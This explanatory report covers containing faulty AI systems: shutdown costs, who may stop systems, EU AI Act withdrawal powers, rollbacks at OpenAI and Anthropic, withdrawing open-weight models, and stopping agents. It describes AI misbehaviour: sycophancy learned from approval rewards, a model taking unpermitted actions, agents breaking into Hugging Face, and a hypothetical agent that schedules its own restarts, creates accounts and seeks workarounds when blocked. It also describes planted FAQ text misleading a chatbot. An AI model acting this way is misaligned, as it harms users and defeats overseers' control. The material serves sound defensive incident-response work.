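The $20,000 figure depends on the refund agent stopping cleanly. At NIST's May 2026 workshop, Saul described AWS customers who improvised containment during an incident and did more damage than the attacker. Killing an agent corrupted the state of systems that relied on it. Rolling back a model broke the services built on it, and isolating a vector store, a common type of retrieval index, took down production. He attributes the damage to companies never having worked out which parts of the business depended on which components. His slides contain no counts or named cases, so they are good evidence that such damage occurs but not of how often it occurs.

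Suppose, for example, that the refund agent pays the customer and then marks the order as refunded. If an engineer kills it between the two steps, the order still looks unpaid, and the agent's replacement pays the customer again. If sorting out the duplicates costs $60,000, the team has to add that to the cost of a shutdown. At a probability of 0.9, shutdown saves only $2,000 an hour compared with approval, so it would take 30 hours to recover the $60,000.

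The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) classifies AI systems by whether operators can observe what is going wrong and whether they can control it. The institute expects operators to suspend too much when they can stop a system but can't see the cause. For example, if a set of documents accidentally includes personal information and operators can't find and isolate the files concerned, they may have to shut down the whole system that draws on the documents.

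The institute therefore wants operators to be able to control the smallest possible unit, such as one data source, one external service or one version of a model. In another of its scenarios, an attacker plants text in a company's list of frequently asked questions, and the call-centre AI starts telling every customer that returns are free. With fine enough controls, the company can switch to a backup copy of the list and keep answering calls instead of suspending its use of AI.

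The Japan AI Safety Institute invented these scenarios to explain its proposal, so they don't test whether it works. Containing a small unit is also risky, because a company that underestimates how far a fault reaches may isolate one data source while the same false text keeps arriving from another. The institute acknowledges that teams can underestimate the scope of an incident as well as overestimate it.

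### Automatic and human decisions

A program can impose a restriction within seconds, even at night, when a person would first have to wake up and read the alert. O'Brien and colleagues recommend automatic measures where a failure spreads quickly or the harm is irreversible, such as a filter that blocks dangerous text before it reaches the user. Because a program acts only on conditions that somebody anticipated, they also want people to be able to trigger the same measures when something looks wrong but no threshold has been reached.

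*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) divides decisions between people and an automated system according to whether the response is reversible. The system deals with intruders in ordinary computer networks, but operators could divide decisions about faulty AI in the same way. It gathers information automatically and can take reversible steps, such as quarantining an inbox, once a second AI has checked the reasoning. A person has to approve serious or irreversible steps, such as shutting down part of a network. Each proposed action comes with a script for undoing it. Elsewhere, the paper requires human approval for any configuration change, so it is unclear how much the system may do alone.

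The system was tested on staged attacks recorded in a real network. It missed 13% of the attacks, and about 91% of its alarms were correct. If it acted on every alarm, roughly one action in eleven would be a mistake. That may be acceptable if an analyst can restore an inbox with one click, but not if the action wipes a disk. The system took a median of 6.3 seconds to go from the first warning to a recommendation, but that doesn't include a human decision, which could easily take longer than all the other stages together.

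The two approaches are compatible because one addresses harm from the fault and the other addresses harm from the restriction. A program should act alone when the fault could do irreversible harm and the restriction is easy to lift, as with removing the refund agent's email tool. A person should decide when the restriction itself would do lasting damage. In the vaccine warehouse, both continuing and stopping could ruin the stock, so the company needs a plan that someone has worked out in advance, with a backup cooling system that can take over.

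The Japan AI Safety Institute suggests that an "AI as an Incident Judge" could one day work out the cause of a fault, choose the smallest sufficient measure and apply it. The institute reports no trials. Such a system would have to correctly determine how far the fault extends, which human teams already find difficult, and an operator would need a way to overrule it.

### Settling authority beforehand

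The *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) from In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before deployment. The plan covers what to do with the system while investigators look for the cause of an incident. In-Q-Tel warns that this search can take weeks.

Without a plan, the team may spend the first hours looking for someone with permission to act. In the refund case, waiting costs an expected $30,000 an hour. If it takes 90 minutes to reach an executive, the expected cost of the delay is $45,000, which is more than two hours of full shutdown would cost.

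Saul advises companies to list the containment options for each component, what each would cost the business, and who may accept that cost. He wants the level of approval to depend on business impact as well as technical severity. The retailer might let the engineer on duty approve measures that cost up to $5,000 an hour and the head of operations those up to $25,000, with anything above that reserved for the chief executive. But the worst faults may need the most expensive measures, which only the people who are hardest to reach can approve. The retailer could name deputies and let the engineer decide if nobody answers within 15 minutes.

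Some organisations let many people stop work. O'Brien and colleagues point to Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker on the production line can pull to halt the line. Amazon adopted the idea for customer service, where support staff can withdraw a product after reports of defects. Restarting can require more agreement than stopping. During the COVID-19 vaccine trials, either the company or an independent safety board could pause a trial after a participant fell ill. AstraZeneca then needed approval from regulators in five countries to resume one of its trials. An AI company could similarly let any engineer pause an agent but let only a smaller group resume it.

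The people who decide also have reasons to delay. A shutdown can reduce a developer's revenue and damage its reputation, and customers may move to a less careful competitor. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had been available long enough for many businesses to depend on it. They expect developers to become more reluctant as customers build more products on a model. They therefore recommend contracts that explicitly allow the developer to restrict a model, so that it doesn't have to negotiate during an incident. It would also help if the person responsible for sales could not veto a shutdown alone.

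Different companies may control different parts of the system. The company in the invoice case can revoke its agent's bank token, but only the model's developer can withdraw the model from all customers. O'Brien and colleagues add that the company whose data centres run the model may also be able to shut it down itself. Each company's plan should therefore include the others' emergency contacts and what each has agreed to do.

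### When outsiders can require withdrawal

The European Union's AI Act gives authorities some power to overrule a company that doesn't act. It distinguishes withdrawal, which stops further supply of a system, from recall, which also covers systems that customers already have.

Under Article 20 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk AI system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate. It must also inform its distributors and any organisations using the system. If the system also threatens health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

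These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as certain kinds of biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The Act will cover systems already on the market by those dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

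Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, national market surveillance authorities, which check whether products are safe, must evaluate any AI system they have good reason to think presents a risk. If the system breaks the Act, the authority must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company does not, the authority must take provisional measures, such as banning the system from the national market. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*, the article has applied since 2 August 2026. The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so an authority acting before then would have to find a breach of another part of the Act, such as its list of prohibited practices.

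Under Article 93, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model, which can perform many different tasks, restrict, withdraw or recall it where necessary and appropriate. It may also request measures to reduce a risk if the Commission's evaluation has raised serious concern about a systemic risk across the EU. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, can first open a dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make any commitments the provider offers legally binding. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Omnibus left the Act's general application date unchanged, so Article 93 has also applied since 2 August 2026.

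The Omnibus also gave the AI Office more power over the AI systems it supervises directly. If a company ignores an order to take corrective action, the office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover.

These powers are too slow for the first response to most faults. Fifteen working days is three weeks, and a fault that costs $100,000 an hour would cost more than $50 million in that time. An authority can set a shorter deadline, but it has to evaluate the system first. The powers are more useful against a company that disputes the fault or refuses to act. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body founded by several leading AI developers. Its report *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) similarly warns against treating a legal duty to report incidents as a substitute for the ability to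 respond to them.

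## Withdrawing a faulty model

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it without waiting for an authority's order, and often without interrupting the service. Users send requests to an address, and the developer decides which version of the model handles them. To withdraw a version, the developer stops sending requests to it everywhere the service runs. The developer has no such control over copies of the weights that others have downloaded.

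### How to withdraw a hosted model

Suppose a company offers a translation model through its own website and two cloud providers. The company is gradually replacing version 7 with version 8, which now answers 30% of requests. A hospital then reports that version 8 sometimes leaves the word "not" out of instructions to patients.

The engineers first halt the release so that the 30% doesn't grow. This includes changing the deployment settings, because large services automatically start extra machines when traffic rises, and each new machine loads the version specified in the settings. They should also postpone unrelated updates. If complaints fall on a day when three other things changed, nobody will know which change helped.

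Next they move traffic back to version 7. Its machines are already running, but they would have to answer about 43% more requests, and if they became overloaded, every customer would lose the service. The engineers therefore move traffic in stages, loading version 7 onto machines that had been running version 8. In the meantime the company can reject requests that would have gone to version 8, because a hospital can call an interpreter if it gets no translation but may not notice a wrong one.

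The engineers then check that version 8 has really gone. It can remain in use in several places after they change the main setting:

| Where version 8 may remain | Why | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Other regions | Each region may have its own settings | Send a test request to each one and read the version in the server's log |
| Cloud partners | Partners may install changes on their own schedule | Ask for confirmation, then test |
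| Customers who selected version 8 by name | Their requests bypass the default | Search the request logs for the name |
| Saved answers (a cache) | The service returns an old answer without running a model | Delete answers saved since version 8 was introduced |
| Conversations already under way | The system may keep sending a user to the same server | Move or end those sessions |
| Backup settings | Overflow traffic may go to version 8 when version 7 is busy | Inspect the settings and simulate a busy period |

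Asking the model for its version is a poor test, since models often get this wrong. The server's log is more reliable.

Finally, the engineers quarantine version 8. They keep its weights, its settings and the software that ran it, but remove every production machine's permission to load them.

CoSAI makes the incident commander accountable for taking a model offline and has engineers carry it out. They consult the legal team and inform the communications team. The company can do most of the legal consultation before an incident by agreeing which faults justify immediate withdrawal.

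### Choosing a version to return to

The translation company knows exactly what version 7 is, but a company that rents its model may not if it selects the model by an alias, a general name such as "latest". *Model Rollback Velocity* (2026), a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, describes two resulting problems. A team may switch back to the alias it used last week and get different weights. Or the developer may change the weights behind the alias while the team changes nothing, so the team first spends half an hour ruling out its own work as the cause. A customer can avoid both problems by using exact version names, if the developer offers them and keeps the old versions available.

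The previous version of a model may also be worse in other ways. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the update made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Its score on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100 after adjustment for length, and from 27.2 to 22.8 on the harder questions. OpenAI has not withdrawn the update. If it did, the 7 October version would be more accurate but more flattering, and the August model would be less accurate than either. Which version to restore would depend on the fault OpenAI wanted to remove.

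#### Why an old version may no longer fit

Developers often change the system around a model when they release a new version, so an old model may return to a system that no longer suits it:

- **Prompts.** Engineers may have told a terse new model to explain its answers fully. The older model, which already did so, may now write three pages.
- **Tools.** If the new model requests a payment in a different format from the old one, the payment software may reject every request from the old model.
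- **Safety filters.** A filter adjusted to the new model's wording may miss the same dangerous answer in the old model's wording. The team may also have removed a filter that only the old model needed.
- **Saved conversations.** A conversation may have grown longer than the old model can read.
- **Retrieval.** Many indexes store each document as a list of numbers calculated by an embedding model, and two embedding models usually produce incompatible lists. A company that restores an old embedding model also has to restore or rebuild the index.

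This helps explain why the rollbacks that Saul described at the NIST workshop broke services that depended on the model. To avoid this, teams usually save the weights, prompts, tool definitions, filters and serving software as one release and restore them together. Restoring a complete old release also brings back any security holes that engineers have closed since, so the team should keep a list of later security fixes and reapply them.

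#### Changing the system prompt

The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. Changing it is much faster than replacing a model, because engineers only have to distribute a few lines of text rather than load weights onto thousands of machines. If the new wording makes things worse, they can restore the old wording just as quickly.

Changing the system prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so the model keeps what it learned in training. It may follow the added instruction in a short exchange and drift back to its old behaviour in a long one. Business customers who connect to the model directly usually write their own system prompts, so a change to the chatbot's prompt doesn't help their users. The instruction can also overcorrect, and a model told not to flatter may start to find fault with good work. A prompt change is useful while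 engineers prepare a rollback, as long as a drop in complaints doesn't lead anyone to cancel it.

### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI responded to a faulty update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, by changing the prompt and then rolling the update back. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. According to Infobae, one Reddit user wrote that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine.

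OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Its staff watched early use over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday they started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that free users got the older version first, overnight, and that paying users were due to follow later on Tuesday. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reported that the older version was running for everyone by late Tuesday.

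The time to contain was therefore about two days, counting from Sunday. The prompt change came within hours, but OpenAI published no measurement of how much it helped, so nobody outside the company can tell how much harm continued until Tuesday.

#### Why the tests missed it

Before its release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations. In an A/B test, a small group of users tried the new model while others kept the old one, and those who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the update. The company later called this the wrong decision.

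The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting this fault, because people often enjoy flattery and the test's measures included how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI had also added those clicks as a reward signal in training, where the model learns to produce answers that score well, so the test partly measured the same approval that the model had learned to win. The new signal and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

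A rollback removes a fault completely only if the restored version predates it. Engadget quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the model too sycophantic. If the problem began before the April update, going back one version would have removed only part of it. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced and said it was still testing further fixes.

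OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release even when the A/B results look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to announce even subtle updates. These announcements would help customers contain faults, since a company whose support chatbot starts agreeing with every complaint can find the cause faster if it knows when the model changed.

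### Anthropic's three overlapping faults

OpenAI knew which update to reverse, but Anthropic faced a harder problem a few months later, when three separate faults affected its Claude models at the same time. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces all three to the software and settings that ran the models. The weights were sound, so restoring an earlier checkpoint would not have fixed the faults.

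| Fault | Models affected | Began | When it was fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | Fix first deployed 4 September; complete on Anthropic's own platform and Google Cloud's Vertex AI by 16 September, and on Amazon Bedrock by 18 September |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, on Anthropic's own service only | 25 August | Ended 28 August for the Opus models and 2 September for Sonnet 4 |
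| Faulty word selection | Haiku 3.5; probably Opus 3 and possibly Sonnet 4, on Anthropic's own service only | 25 or 26 August | Rolled back 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3; later also for Sonnet 4 as a precaution |

The first fault sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming feature that would let the model read much longer texts. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic between servers, which unintentionally misrouted many more requests. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. It was lower on the cloud partners' platforms, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 traffic on Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

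A small share of faulty requests can affect a large share of users. If each request has an independent 0.8% chance of going wrong, someone who makes 45 requests has about a 30% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.992<sup>45</sup>). Anthropic found that about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, its programming tool, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. The failures were less evenly spread than the calculation assumes, because the share of misrouted requests varied and the system tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server. Some people therefore got repeated bad answers while their colleagues saw nothing wrong.

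The second fault made the models occasionally produce text that didn't belong, such as Thai characters in an English answer or obvious errors in code. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes a notice from Anthropic at the time, whose dates match this fault. Anthropic had rolled back the software for Opus 4.1 after 56.5 hours and then discovered that Opus 4 had the same problem. Sonnet 4 continued to produce corrupted text until 2 September, five days after the Opus models recovered. When engineers find a fault in software that several models share, they need to check all of those models immediately.

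#### A repair that exposed an older fault

The third fault came from an attempted repair. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and other software then selects one. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software for one type of chip sometimes dropped the most probable token, and added a workaround. Engineers later traced the problem to parts of the calculation that used different numerical precision, so they rounded differently and gave different results for which token was most probable.

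In August 2025 engineers corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed. The workaround had also been hiding a separate fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. Without the workaround, that method sometimes returned completely wrong results. The errors could depend on which operations ran before or after the method, or on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools.

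Anthropic rolled back the change, although it could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4. It also switched to an exact method of selecting tokens, accepting a small loss of efficiency. This let it stop using the faulty method while it worked with the chip's software team on a repair. The case is an example of containment before eradication, and of how restoring or removing one component can expose a fault in another.

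#### Why diagnosis took so long

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic at first could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August. By then the three faults were producing different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints appeared to contradict each other. Anyone who fixed one fault would still have seen complaints about the other two and might have concluded that the fix had failed.

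Anthropic gives several other reasons for the delay. Its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules restricted engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which protected users but kept the engineers from seeing many of the examples they needed. And when complaints jumped on 29 August, the team did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change, which had seemed routine.

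A list of every recent change, with its time and the platforms it reached, would have made that connection easier to spot. Reversing the traffic change would probably have brought the share of misrouted requests back towards 0.8% before anyone understood the fault. Trying this on suspicion alone would have been reasonable, since engineers can usually undo a reversal quickly if it doesn't help.

The incident also ended at different times on different platforms. On 12 September, Anthropic reported in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had deployed mitigations for each cause and saw no ongoing problems. It marked the incident as resolved on 17 September. According to the postmortem, the routing fix finished rolling out on Anthropic's own platform and Vertex AI on 16 September, and on Bedrock on 18 September. Few requests were still at risk on Bedrock, but a customer there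 who relied on the log would have believed that the fix was complete a day too early. Listing each platform separately in the log would have avoided this.

### Withdrawals in 2026

Anthropic had a similar problem in spring 2026, this time in its products, when users complained about Claude Code for six weeks. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three unrelated changes in March and April each affected a different share of traffic on its own schedule, so users' experience depended on when they worked and which features they used. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* adds that the changes also affected two related products, and that the company resolved all three by 20 April. Anthropic immediately confirmed that the faults had not affected its API, the direct connection that businesses use. That narrowed the search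 to the products' own software and meant that the company didn't have to withdraw a model.

In 2026, OpenAI temporarily withdrew a model to which it had given some employees limited access. The model was trained to work on difficult problems for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) says that the model took unwanted actions of kinds that the company's tests had not covered. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI built new tests from the failures, trained the model to take fewer actions without permission, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and gave users more visibility and control.

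OpenAI found that when the model improved on the new tests, it also behaved more safely in real use. This is encouraging, but it is the developer's account of its own model. The withdrawal was simple because the model had few users and no outside customers. OpenAI didn't need an older version that could do the same work, and nobody had built a business on the new one.

Stopping a model before its release is simpler still. In late September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later. Customers kept using the existing model in the meantime, so the main drawback was the delay.

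#### When users want the old model

Users may resist even a well-planned withdrawal. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed earlier models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. Many people, especially those who used ChatGPT for companionship, found GPT-5 colder, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, said that removing old models suddenly had been a mistake, according to The Daily Dot's *ChatGPT is retiring some of its models ahead of Valentine's Day* (2026).

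OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, this time with notice, and left it available through the API. It moved existing conversations to GPT-5.2, along with the custom chatbots that users had built on the older models. Leaving the API open did no harm because this was an ordinary retirement. If a company withdrew a model because of a dangerous fault, leaving the API open would keep every application that used it exposed. The company would also have to move users without the notice that made the second retirement easier, so it should at least explain the fault and let them export their work.

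### When other people have the weights

All of these withdrawals were possible because the developer controlled the machines the models ran on. Suppose OpenAI had published the weights of its sycophantic GPT-4o update on 25 April 2025. By the time the company recognised the fault two days later, thousands of people could have downloaded the model, and some could have built products on it. OpenAI could have published a better version on 29 April, but it could not have replaced the copies other people were running.

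Publication is irrevocable in this practical sense, and often legally as well. Some common open licences, such as Apache 2.0, irrevocably permit people to use a work as long as they keep to the terms. A developer that released a faulty model under a more restrictive licence may be able to sue people who continue to use it, but must find them first.

The same independence can protect users. Someone with a local copy can keep an exact version for years, and no developer can change it without the user knowing. If a new release is faulty, the user can return to the old files on their disk. However, they have to discover the fault themselves or learn about it from someone else.

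#### What a hub can do

Most people who download an open model get it from a hub, a site such as Hugging Face. When a developer or researcher reports a fault, the hub has four main options.

Removing a faulty model's files from its page on a hub stops new downloads from that page. It also stops some existing users, because many programs fetch their model from the hub each time they start on a new machine. Those programs will fail, perhaps at a bad moment, but their owners will at least notice. Programs with a saved copy will continue as before.

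A model hub can restrict access to a faulty model, for example by requiring people to identify themselves and obtain approval. This suits a model that researchers need to study but the public shouldn't use. It also gives the hub a list of people to warn later if necessary.

The site hosting a faulty model can put a warning on the model's page, but a program that downloads the files automatically may not read it.

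Finally, the hub can usually notify the faulty model's owner directly, along with the owners of other models on the site that declare it as their parent. It may not be able to reach everyone who downloaded the model, because hubs often let people download open models without an account.

For a serious fault, it is probably best for the hub to block downloads, quarantine the files and leave the page up with an explanation. If the hub deletes the whole page, users who search for the model won't find out why it disappeared, and they may download a copy from a less careful host. The hub should also prevent anyone else from taking the model's name. Otherwise, an attacker could upload a malicious model under that name, and programs that still request it would download the attacker's files.

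#### What a hub cannot do

A hub can't delete copies on laptops, company servers or other sites, and it usually can't tell how many there are. Removing a model may prompt people to share their copies more widely if they suspect censorship or need the model for their work.

A faulty model's descendants also pose a problem. People compress models to run on smaller machines, merge them with others, and fine-tune them for new tasks. Each step produces new files under a new name, and the fault may survive. Most descendants may come from other descendants, as the family tree of IBM's Granite 3.1 showed, so notifying only the owners of the direct ones could miss the rest. Removing every descendant without testing would be excessive, since further training may have removed the fault from some.

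Malicious models need a different response from models that only give bad answers. Some file formats, including Python's "pickle" format, can contain code that runs when someone loads the model. Deleting the file afterwards doesn't undo what the code did. Anyone who loaded a malicious file should treat the machine as compromised, disconnect it, and revoke any credentials stored on it.

#### Writing an advisory that people can use

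The remaining measure is often an advisory, a public notice on how to check for the faulty model and what to do about it. People who have copies must act on it themselves.

Suppose a university publishes a model that summarises hospital letters. Version 1.2 came out on 3 March. On 20 May a doctor finds that it sometimes reports a drug allergy as "no known allergies". An advisory that says "some versions of our model may be unreliable" would be almost useless, because a hospital's engineer would not know whether it applied to her copy. She needs the following:

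- the full name of the model on the hub, the version number and the dates when it was available;
- the cryptographic hash of each faulty file, so that she can check her copy even if somebody has renamed it;
- the names and hashes of known compressed copies and other descendants, marked as confirmed, suspected or tested and clear;
- a short test, such as ten sample letters with the correct summaries, and how often the faulty version fails it;
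- what to do now, such as stop using version 1.2 for allergies and return to version 1.1, and which patients' summaries to check.

The test matters for altered copies. If someone compressed version 1.2 and then fine-tuned it, the resulting model won't match any of the published hashes but may still miss allergies. She therefore can't rule out the fault from a mismatch, although a matching hash proves that she has the faulty files. The test can also miss the fault. If it appears in one letter in 50, ten letters will reveal it only about 18% of the time, and she would need about 150 suitable letters for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

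The university should publish the same notice on the model's page, in its code repository and anywhere else that users look for updates. It should also publish a machine-readable version, so that a company with an inventory of its models could automatically check every hash against the notice instead of relying on an engineer to see the news.

#### How long withdrawn models stay in use

Measurements are scarce, and the clearest is for a hosted model. The Daily Dot reported that by early 2026, almost two years after GPT-4o's launch, 0.1% of users were choosing it on a given day. If ChatGPT still had at least the 500 million weekly users it reported in April 2025, that would be at least half a million people. They had selected an old model when newer ones were available, so the figure is better evidence of attachment to the model than of failure to switch.

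OpenAI could count those people because each request reached its servers. Developers normally receive no such data about models that others download and run themselves. Hubs publish download counts, but these are a poor measure of use, because one company may download a model a thousand times through automated tests while another downloads it once and uses it for three years. After a model is removed, its download count stops rising even if every copy is still running.

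Downloaded models probably stay in use longer through neglect. ChatGPT users had to choose GPT-4o each time, whereas a hospital that installed version 1.2 will keep using it until somebody replaces it. The university could partly measure continued use by asking hospitals to confirm that they have switched and publishing the number that have not replied.

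## Stopping a faulty agent

Withdrawing a model stops it from producing text, but an agent may already have started things that don't need a model to continue. Suppose the invoice agent runs on a company server, where it can write and start small programs. By the time the accountant finds the eleven payments, the agent has also:

- started a script that emails the wrong account number to customers;
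- placed 14 payments in the bank's queue for Friday;
- started two sub-agents (agents that work under its direction) to ask suppliers for missing invoices;
- scheduled a job that starts a new copy of the agent at 2 a.m. every night;
- created an account in the accounting system so that the nightly copy can log in.

Closing the agent ends only one process (a running program). The script is a separate process and will keep running. The bank will still send Friday's payments, the sub-agents will keep writing to suppliers, and a new copy of the agent will start at 2 a.m. The sixth of the ten practices from NIST, NSA and CISA is to shut down the unwanted activity, and the agent's own process is only a small part of that activity here.

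### What each action leaves active

Responders have seven main ways to stop an agent and whatever it has started. Each one leaves something active if they do nothing else.

| Action | What it stops | What stays active if it is the only action |
|---|---|---|
| Deny model output | New decisions by the agent | Scripts, queued payments, scheduled jobs and every valid credential |
| Remove tools | New actions through those tools | Anything the tools have already started; the agent's other tools |
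| Revoke credentials | New requests to the systems that accepted them | Requests those systems have already accepted; programs on the company's own server |
| Block network access | Contact between the agent's server and other systems | Programs that change or delete files on the server; work already handed to outside systems |
| Freeze queued work | Actions that are waiting to run | The agent, which can still act directly |
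| Stop sub-agents | The sub-agents' own work | The main agent, which can start more of them; scripts the sub-agents left behind |
| Disable scheduled jobs and accounts it created | Later restarts and logins | Everything that is running now |

Cutting off model output is often the quickest way to stop a faulty agent, because a developer can do it to many agents before anyone knows which are faulty. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI cut off frontier-model output for every research run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the runs one by one to decide which could safely resume.

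Revoking credentials takes more care because an access token usually works for a fixed period, and many systems accept it until it expires without checking with the issuer that it is still valid. If the company disables the agent's account, the agent can't get a new token, but the current one may still work. The team therefore has to make the receiving system reject the token, or block the connection until the token expires. The team should also revoke every other credential the agent could have read, including those issued for unrelated work.

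An administrator can sometimes stop a whole group of agents with one action. Companies that register agents with Microsoft's login system create them from a shared template called a blueprint. Virtualization Review's *AI Agents Taking Over the World* (2026) explains that disabling a blueprint disables all its instances, which can number 250. This saves time when the fault lies in the template, but it also stops healthy agents. *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2025), a third-party log of edits to Microsoft's manuals, records two other measures, which are preventing agent identities from logging in and optionally blocking the creation of new ones. Neither would reveal the account that the invoice agent created in the accounting system.

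Scheduled jobs and new accounts are easy to miss because they show no activity until they run or are used. The team can search each system for items that the agent created since the earliest time the fault could have begun. This works well only if the agent has its own identity. If it logs in as the accountant, the records won't show whether the accountant or the agent created an account. Microsoft is extending its system to give more kinds of agents separate identities, partly so that companies can tell a person's actions from an agent's, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions when they stray from the job* (2026).

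### Choosing the order

A sensible order depends on when each item will next do harm. In the invoice case, the script sends emails continuously, the agent makes a payment every few minutes, the nightly copy starts at 2 a.m., and the queued payments leave on Friday. If the accountant raises the alarm on Wednesday morning, the team could proceed as follows:

1. One engineer denies model output to the agent and both sub-agents. At the same time, another has the email service reject the script's token, and a third revokes the bank token.
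2. They suspend the script and the agents, and block the server's network access except for the connection that they are using themselves.
3. They copy the evidence.
4. Before 2 a.m., they disable the nightly job and the account it uses.
5. Before Friday, they ask the bank to freeze the 14 queued payments, and check each against the approved list.
6. They search for anything else that the agent created.

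Cutting off the agent's model output early helps. An agent that still receives output may respond to a missing tool or a rejected password by trying another way to finish its task, which leaves the team more actions to find. The team should freeze the bank's queue rather than empty it, because some of the 14 suppliers are probably genuine and the queue is also evidence.

In the vaccine warehouse, the team would start the backup cooling before denying model output, unless the agent was already raising the temperature.

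### Suspending or killing a process

An operating system can suspend a process or kill it. A suspended process stops running but keeps its place and its contents in memory, so an engineer can examine it and perhaps resume it. Killing a process releases its memory, which destroys any evidence that existed only there.

A killed agent can also start running again. Many servers run a supervisor, a program that restarts other programs when they crash. It may handle a killed agent as if it had crashed and start a new copy within seconds, so engineers have to disable automatic restarts first. Suspending the agent often avoids this problem, although some supervisors also replace programs that stop responding.

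Suspension has its own drawbacks. A suspended process keeps its files open and may hold a lock on a database record, so other programs have to wait for that record. Its credentials remain valid, and any other processes it started keep running. Somebody can also resume it by mistake. It is therefore usually best to suspend the process, copy its memory and then kill it. If the harm is serious and suspension doesn't work at once, the team should kill the process immediately.

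Neither suspending nor killing an agent's process finishes a half-done task. If a refund agent has paid a customer but not yet marked the order as refunded, someone has to mark it so that a replacement agent doesn't pay the customer again.

### How many calls get through

The script in the invoice case calls the email service twice a second, and each call sends one customer the wrong account number. If the script's access token is valid for another 60 minutes when the team gives the order to stop, the number of further emails depends on what the team stops.

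| What the team does | When the emails stop | Further emails |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the script itself | After 35 seconds | 2 × 35 = 70 |
| Has the email service reject the token | After 5 minutes | 2 × 300 = 600 |
| Disables the agent's account, but leaves the current token valid | When the token expires, after 60 minutes | 2 × 3,600 = 7,200 |
| Denies model output only | When the token expires, unless the script can renew it | At least 7,200 |

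If the team only blocks the model's output, the agent could stop within 35 seconds while the script sends 7,130 more emails. A dashboard that tracks only the model's activity would show a successful stop. Many systems also issue a longer-lived refresh token, which a program can exchange for new access tokens, so the emails may continue for days if the account stays active. Disabling the account normally prevents the exchange, and the emails then stop after an hour at most.

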